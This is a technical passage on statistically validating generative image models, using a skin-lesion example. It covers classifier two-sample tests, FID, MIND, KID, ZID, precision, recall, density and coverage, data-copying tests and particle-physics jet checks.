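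The original datasets were also small, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones. Two forests trained on different halves of such data can easily disagree.

This dispute matters for GANs because a generator chosen for its high score under one validator will tend to score lower under a second. This happened in the earlier model of correlated errors, even though the team had only selected among existing generators. A team should therefore compare the drop for generated images with the drop for unseen real images that have the same score under the first validator. Suppose classifier A gives a group of real lesion photographs an average probability of 0.95 for the correct label, and classifier B gives them 0.90. If generated images also average 0.95 under A but get 0.60 under B, their score drops by 0.35. The real photographs drop by 0.05, so the suspicious part of the gap is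 0.30.

Agreement between the classifiers does not guarantee quality either. In the repeated searches, one method still produced molecules unsuitable as drugs, with repeated ring structures and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, even though the control scores stayed close to the optimization score.

### How validators wear out

Renz and colleagues recommend stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This is sensible, but the control classifier then helps select the result, so its score is no longer independent evidence about that result. Any validator's score becomes weaker evidence each time it influences a decision.

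Reusing a validator to choose among generators makes its results less reliable, partly because of chance. Suppose the skin-lesion team trains 50 equally good generators, each with a true C2ST accuracy of 0.53. With 1,000 test items and independent errors, the lowest of the 50 measured accuracies will average about 0.494. The team would pick that generator and report that a classifier could not distinguish its images from real ones. On new test data, the accuracy for that generator would be about 0.53.

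New data would not help with a validator's systematic errors, such as being unable to detect a ripple. The team needs a validator with a different design to address those errors.

Validation also becomes less reliable with repeated use when a new classifier is trained each time. The team usually keeps the same real test photographs and training procedure, and it gradually learns which generators do well with them. The real photographs are harder to replace than the generated images.

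Repeating a test until the generator passes is especially misleading. With 1,000 test items, a generator whose true C2ST accuracy is 0.53 has a 40% chance of passing. If a team makes three attempts with fresh data and reports only the best, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 78%.

### Splitting the data and limiting the looks

The team can limit this wear by deciding in advance what each real photograph is for. Suppose it has 2,100 photographs, 300 for each kind of lesion. A reasonable division by patient would be:

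| Photographs | Use | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | Training the generator and discriminator | Without limit |
| 420 | Choosing settings and checkpoints, planting defects, developing the C2ST | Without limit, but not as final evidence |
| 420 | Final C2ST, and reference images for the held-out validator | Once, on one finished generator |

If the team trains its final classifier on half of the last 420 photographs, it has 210 left for testing, or 420 test items with an equal number of generated images. Even a perfect classifier would then detect a defect 80% of the time only if the defect appeared in about 12% of the images. The team can double the number of test items by using cross-validation, in which several classifiers each train on most of the data and test on the rest. Because those classifiers share training data, a permutation test, which repeats the procedure with shuffled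 labels, is safer than the formula above for judging the result.

Langevin and colleagues argue that holding back data for a control model weakens the model that guides the search, and may be impossible with small datasets. A held-out validator pretrained on other data avoids part of this problem, but the team still needs unseen photographs to compare with the generated ones.

If the team must look at the final set more than once, it should fix the number of looks beforehand. The usual correction for repeated tests divides the 5% threshold by that number. This prevents false alarms, but here it makes a bad generator more likely to pass. A better rule sets a maximum acceptable accuracy in advance and requires the upper confidence limit to fall below it. If the maximum is 0.55, a measured accuracy of 0.53 on 1,000 items fails, because its 95% upper limit is 0.556. With five planned looks, dividing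 5% by five gives a 99% upper limit, which is 0.567.

A team that wants to keep adding test items until it finds a difference can use the approach in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022), which bases the C2ST on e-values instead of the usual p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when there is no difference. One simple version starts at 1 and, for each new test item, is multiplied by twice the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the labels are random, the chance that this value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it. A value that stays low is not evidence that the generator is good.

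The final report should give the accuracy with its confidence interval, the number of generators tested and times the results were checked beforehand, and the result of comparing real images with real images. It should also give the smallest deliberately added defect that the classifier detected. An accuracy of 0.51 is much more informative if the same classifier reliably detected blur added to 5% of images than if it missed blur added to half of them.

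## Statistical tests of the whole distribution

Suppose the skin-lesion team's generator makes convincing melanomas, but only 2% of them are early-stage, compared with 20% of the real ones. A validator that scores each image separately can miss this, because no single image is wrong. A test has to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones to detect wrong proportions or missing variety. The C2ST does this by training a new classifier for each generator. Other tests apply a fixed formula, usually to features from a pretrained network, so they are quicker to run and easier to repeat.

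FID also compares two sets, but it uses only their means and covariances, which can be the same for very different sets.

### Four points that match a Gaussian

In a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Now take a generator that produces only four points, all equally often:

$$(\sqrt2,\,0),\quad(-\sqrt2,\,0),\quad(0,\,\sqrt2),\quad(0,\,-\sqrt2)$$

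The points are symmetric about the origin, so their mean is zero. The square of the first coordinate is 2 at two points and 0 at the other two, so that coordinate's variance is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. The second coordinate also has variance 1. At every point one coordinate is zero, so the covariance is zero. The Fréchet distance to the Gaussian is therefore zero, although the generator has only four outputs.

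This is a small case of a general construction in *MIND*, which can match any mean and covariance in d dimensions with at most 2d points. Inception produces 2,048 features, so 4,096 suitable feature vectors would be enough for an FID of zero. The researchers tried to approach this with actual images by starting with 4,096 copies of one image and adjusting each copy until its features came close to one of the required vectors. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, FID fell to about 11% of its starting value, although the images would still have looked identical to a person. A batch of identical images starts with a very high FID, so the final value may still have been poor in absolute terms.

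### Comparing sorted projections

The same researchers propose a replacement, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND). It picks a random direction in feature space and reduces each image to one number, its position along that direction. It then sorts the real and generated numbers separately, and averages the squared difference between numbers of the same rank. Repeating this for many directions gives

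$$\text{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{sort}(u_i^{\top}X)_j-\text{sort}(u_i^{\top}Y)_j\big)^2$$

where X and Y are the features of n generated and n real images, the u_i are M random directions, and d is the number of features. The factor 3d only brings the values close to those of FID.

In the four-point example, the generator's positions along the first axis are −√2, 0, 0 and √2, while the Gaussian's form a continuous bell curve. The average squared difference is about 0.20. Along a diagonal, the generator's positions are all −1 or 1, and the difference is about 0.40. MIND is therefore above zero. If MIND were computed over every direction with unlimited data, it would be zero only for identical distributions.

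MIND also needs fewer images than FID. In one test it reliably separated a diffusion model's images from real ones with 5,000 images per set, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND can still be manipulated. Adjusting the 4,096 copies lowered it to 31% of its starting value, even though the adjustment targeted only the mean and covariance.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and KID

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares images in pairs. A function called a kernel, k, gives each pair a similarity, and the squared MMD is

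$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x' are two real images, and y and y' are two generated ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.3 between two real images, 0.3 between a real and a generated image, and 0.5 between two generated images. The squared MMD is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2. The generated images are too similar to each other, as they would be after mode collapse.

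The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but in practice its sensitivity depends on the bandwidth, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) has no bandwidth to choose because it uses a cubic polynomial kernel on Inception features. Unlike FID's estimate, KID's is correct on average at any sample size.

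A cubic kernel detects differences in average, spread and skewness, but nothing beyond the third power of the features. The four points are as symmetric as the Gaussian, so their third-order averages are also zero, and their exact KID is zero. The two distributions first differ at the fourth power, whose average for one coordinate is 2 for the four points and 3 for the Gaussian. In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same limit using two mixtures of Gaussians with the same mean and covariance as a single Gaussian. The Fréchet distance could not distinguish the mixtures from the single Gaussian, and MMD could do so only with a fourth-order kernel.

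MMD also doesn't show whether the generated images are too varied or not varied enough. If the similarity were 0.5 for two real images and 0.3 for two generated ones, the result would again be 0.2, although the generated images would now be too varied.

### Noise that beats real photographs

Alfarra and colleagues had already obtained good FIDs for images of noise. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) repeated this by matching only the mean and covariance of Inception features, and tested whether another statistic could distinguish the noise images from real photographs. Chen started with 512 noise images of 64×64 pixels and adjusted them by gradient descent until their feature mean and covariance approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. For comparison, Chen scored 512 other real photographs against the same reference set.

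| Measure | Held-out photographs | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 58.6 | 24.7 |
| KID | 0.000009 | −0.00005 |
| ZID score | 0.86 | 17.2 |
| Share of shuffled scores at least as high as the ZID score | 163 of 499 | 0 of 499 |

The noise images remained unrecognizable, yet their FID was far better than that of the photographs. The photographs' FID was high because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features well. The noise images had an advantage because the optimization fitted them to that particular reference set, including its random peculiarities. KID was close to zero for both sets, so it did not distinguish them either.

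ZID is Chen's own measure. It pools the two sets and measures the similarity of every pair in three ways, once with a ranking of near neighbours and twice with Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow. For each, it adds up the similarities within the real set (U_x) and within the generated set (U_y). It then forms a weighted sum of the two totals, which for a kernel amounts to MMD, and their difference, D = U_x − U_y. This gives six numbers, which ZID standardizes and converts to tail probabilities r, the chance of a value at least that extreme under a normal curve. With these in increasing order, the score is

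$$S=-\log\,\min\Big(1,\ \min_{i}\frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}\Big)$$

One extreme number is enough to produce a high score, and the other five cannot cancel it.

A permutation test then shows whether a score is higher than chance would explain. If both sets came from the same distribution, the labels "real" and "generated" would be arbitrary, so the test shuffles them many times and recalculates the score each time. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 499 shuffles, the held-out photographs get (1 + 163)/500 = 0.328, which is consistent with chance, and the noise gets 1/500 = 0.002, the lowest possible value. The same procedure works for FID, KID or any other measure that compares two sets.

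Chen points out, though, that the 0.002 is not a valid p-value. A permutation test assumes that the two sets are independent samples, but the noise images were optimized together to fit the same photographs used to evaluate them. The result shows that ZID registers a large difference between these two particular sets, but it does not measure a generator's error rate.

### Too little or too much spread

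If generated images resemble each other more than real ones do, U_y is unusually large and D is negative. A negative D therefore indicates too little spread, and a positive D indicates too much. ZID reports a direction only when this part of the score is statistically significant and the similarity measures with a clear signal agree on the direction.

The wide kernel gave −3.5 for the noise images and the narrow one gave +4.3, so the images were too alike on a broad scale but had too few very similar pairs. ZID did not show the direction of the difference.

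The result was clearer for DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that Chen tested on six ImageNet classes at four guidance strengths. By ZID, the images in all six classes had too much spread at the lowest strength, 1, and too little at 2, 4 and 8. FID, KID and the ZID score were all best at strength 2 on average, but none of them shows that the images have too much spread below that strength and too little above it. BigGAN samples had too little spread at every truncation setting Chen tried. A team that knows its samples have too little spread can loosen truncation or weaken guidance.

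### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Other measures score realism and variety separately, using spheres in feature space. The sphere around each image reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so it is small where images are close together and large where they are sparse.

| Measure | Calculation | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated images inside at least one real image's sphere | Unrealistic images |
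| Recall | Share of real images inside at least one generated image's sphere | Missing variety |
| Density | Average number of real images' spheres that contain a generated image, divided by k | Unrealistic images |
| Coverage | Share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image | Missing variety |

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage because precision and recall were sensitive to outliers and could fail to detect that two distributions were identical. An unusual real photograph has a large sphere, and precision accepts any poor image that falls inside it. With k = 5, an image inside only that sphere adds 1/5 to the density calculation, while an image in a crowded region may add 1 or more. Recall has the corresponding weakness with generated outliers, because scattered, unrealistic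 images have large spheres that can contain many real photographs. Coverage avoids this by drawing spheres only around real images.

The guidance experiment shows why a team should report both kinds of measure. At the lowest guidance strength, recall averaged 0.75 but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65, depending on the class. At the highest, precision reached 0.89 in a case where recall was 0.025. Density can mislead in the same way. When Chen used truncation to restrict the variety of StyleGAN2 faces, density rose from 0.96 to 1.94 while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22.

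Coverage depends on realism as well as variety. Kansal and colleagues multiplied the variance of a Gaussian by ten, which left it still including everything in the original distribution. Recall stayed at 1.00, but coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.58. The lower value is defensible because samples like the real data had become rarer, but a team that read it as mode collapse would try to fix the wrong problem.

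### A systematic check

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested these four measures and eight alternatives on simple artificial data where the right answer is known. It judged each measure on 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Density passed 18, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9. None of the alternatives passed more than 13.

None of the twelve measures properly registered a large difference in one feature when many others were identical, or reliably distinguished continuous values from rounded ones. The results of all twelve also kept changing with dataset size beyond 1,000 real data points.

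In a check called "mode collapse", the real data formed two clusters and the synthetic data formed a single wide cluster that covered both. All six measures of variety failed the basic criterion in this check. The researchers also tested the more familiar GAN failure, in which clusters are missing, by removing nine of ten clusters from the synthetic data. Coverage responded correctly whether the clusters vanished one at a time or all shrank together, but recall did so only when they vanished one at a time.

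The totals are a poor guide for choosing a measure, because 13 of the 30 criteria require values close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases, which matters little to a team that only wants to know which of two generators is better. Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect measure can be useful, but they argue that one that fails on simple data is unlikely to do better on complex data. They advise against using any of the twelve measures to decide whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

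Chen compared a wider range of tests on Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images. In each trial, Chen took two sets of 200 images and altered the features of one set. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test detected the change, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Change to one set | ZID | FID | KID | Density | Coverage | C2ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 97 | 8 | 6 | 96 | 18 | 3 |
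| Random noise added | 68 | 7 | 7 | 86 | 39 | 5 |
| Average shifted | 91 | 67 | 97 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Two of ten classes missing | 85 | 93 | 88 | 6 | 86 | 15 |

FID was the best test for missing classes and nearly useless for a small loss of spread, while density showed the opposite pattern. ZID performed well on all four, but Chen designed it, and other researchers have not yet confirmed its advantage. The C2ST did worst overall, but it used one small network and had to split 200 images per set between training and testing. It would probably have detected more with more data or a stronger classifier.

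### Testing for copied training images

A generator that repeats its training images can pass all of these tests, since its output has the right variety and proportions. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) confirmed this in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, using a simple model that they could set to reproduce its training points almost exactly. FID and an early version of precision and recall gave nearly the same values for the copying model as for a well-fitted one.

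Their own test uses three sets, which are the training images, held-out real images and generated images. It measures the distance from each held-out and each generated image to the nearest training image. If the generator has not copied, a generated image should be the farther one in about half of all pairs of a held-out and a generated image. Let U be the number of pairs in which it is farther, with n held-out and m generated images. The test statistic is

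$$Z_U=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

A strongly negative Z_U suggests copying, and a strongly positive one suggests generated images unlike the real data. Suppose the skin-lesion team has 420 images of each kind, and the generated image is farther from the training set in 45% of pairs. Z_U is then about −2.5, which would be unusual without copying.

A generator may copy some kinds of image and do badly on others, so Meehan and colleagues divide the feature space into regions, test each one, and average the results. When they tested BigGAN images of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, the images were closer to the training set than held-out photographs were, unless truncation was almost off. Truncation could explain this even if BigGAN did not reproduce particular photographs, because it favours typical images, which tend to have closer neighbours than unusual ones. The evidence was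 also thin, with 50 held-out photographs per class and only three regions.

Copies and poor images can still cancel out when the space is divided into regions. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) mixed near-copies with samples too far from the training data. At the lower rates of copying, the test missed the copies even in the most suspicious region. An alternative test that examined the neighbourhood of each training point separately found them. A team working with patients' photographs should therefore also look at the closest pairs directly.

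### Checking known physical quantities

Physicists need strict validation because simulated data enter directly into their measurements. They also have the advantage of conventional simulators, which can supply trustworthy reference data. GANs were common in this field, but according to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, diffusion models and the related flow-matching models now produce the best samples. The validation problem is the same for all these models.

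Kansal and colleagues tested validation methods on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They distorted simulated jets in ways typical of generative models and trained two classifiers to separate the distorted jets from the originals. One classifier received the individual particles, and the other received 36 physical quantities calculated from them. The researchers also computed a Fréchet distance on those 36 quantities and a distance between the distributions of jet mass alone.

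| Distortion | AUC, classifier on particles | AUC, classifier on physical quantities | Fréchet distance (×1,000) | Jet-mass distance (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Jet masses blurred | 0.52 | 0.53 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Jet masses blurred and shifted | 0.54 | 0.55 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| Tail of the mass distribution missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Particle momenta blurred | 0.93 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
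| Particle momenta shifted | 0.99 | 0.92 | 29.1 | 5.8 |

The classifiers easily detected changes to the particles but did little better than chance on the three distortions of jet mass, which the Fréchet distance clearly detected. The researchers made these distortions by changing how often jets of each mass appeared, so each jet was still realistic. Even an ideal classifier can barely tell two sets apart when each jet is only slightly more common in one than in the other. An AUC of 0.52 may therefore be close to the best possible, even though anyone who used the data to measure jet masses would get the wrong answer.

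Kansal and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the classifiers had no sensitivity to these three distortions. They did not calculate how much the AUC varies by chance. With 10,000 test jets of each kind, its standard error at chance level would be about 0.004, so an AUC of 0.52 would be strong evidence of a difference. The missing tail, with an AUC of 0.50, would probably still have gone undetected.

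Comparing a single known quantity was simple and effective here. The jet-mass distance sorts the masses in each set and compares them rank by rank, much as MIND does along one direction, and it increased under every distortion. A physicist can also see from it what is wrong, which an AUC does not show. However, it does not measure how quantities vary together. When Kansal and colleagues compared two GANs, MPGAN and GAPT, the jet-mass distances were almost equal (0.54 and 0.56), but the Fréchet distances on all 36 quantities were clearly different (0.30 and 0.66).

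The skin-lesion team could compare the diameter, colour and asymmetry of real and generated lesions, and how often hairs cross the image. It should also compare how pairs of these quantities vary together, because a generator might get the sizes and colours right but combine them wrongly. If the team uses a neural network to outline the lesions, that network's errors will affect the measurements. If the team adds lesion diameter to the generator's training objective, diameter is no longer an independent check.

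### Blind spots in the features

A better statistical test cannot recover information that the feature network has discarded. If shrinking the images for Inception removes a fine ripple, every test that uses Inception features will miss it, so five good results on those features are much weaker evidence than they seem. The team should repeat at least one test with a differently trained network, and another on quantities measured directly from full-size images.

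### When a large sample rejects a useful generator

*Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that does rely on a trained classifier. The classifier estimates how much more or less common each kind of item is in the generated data than in real data, and the researchers calibrate the result by running the same procedure on sets of real data. The calibration provides the statistical baseline that Kansal and colleagues' classifiers lacked. The classifier's output also shows where the generator is wrong.

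They applied it to a normalizing flow, a generator built from reversible steps, which had learned a four-dimensional mixture of Gaussians from 500,000 examples. Only the number of generated items in the test changed:

| Generated items tested | Typical discrepancy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 |
| 20,000 | 3.70 |
| 40,000 | 5.93 |

The generator passes easily with 5,000 items and fails decisively with 40,000. The rejection is correct because the generator has a small error. That error would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in an analysis of 5,000 items, but it could bias the result of an analysis of 40,000. It is therefore useful to know the sample size at which a test begins to reject a generator. Here the typical discrepancy reached three standard deviations at about 15,000 items.

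Current image generators often fail such tests at modest sample sizes. In Chen's experiments, BigGAN got the lowest possible p-value at every truncation setting with 450 images in each set, so the p-value could not show which setting was best. The skin-lesion team would learn more by deciding in advance which errors it can tolerate and then testing for them. For example, if early melanomas must make up between 15% and 25% of its synthetic melanomas, the team can have a dermatologist label a random sample and check whether the confidence interval for the proportion of early melanomas lies within that range.
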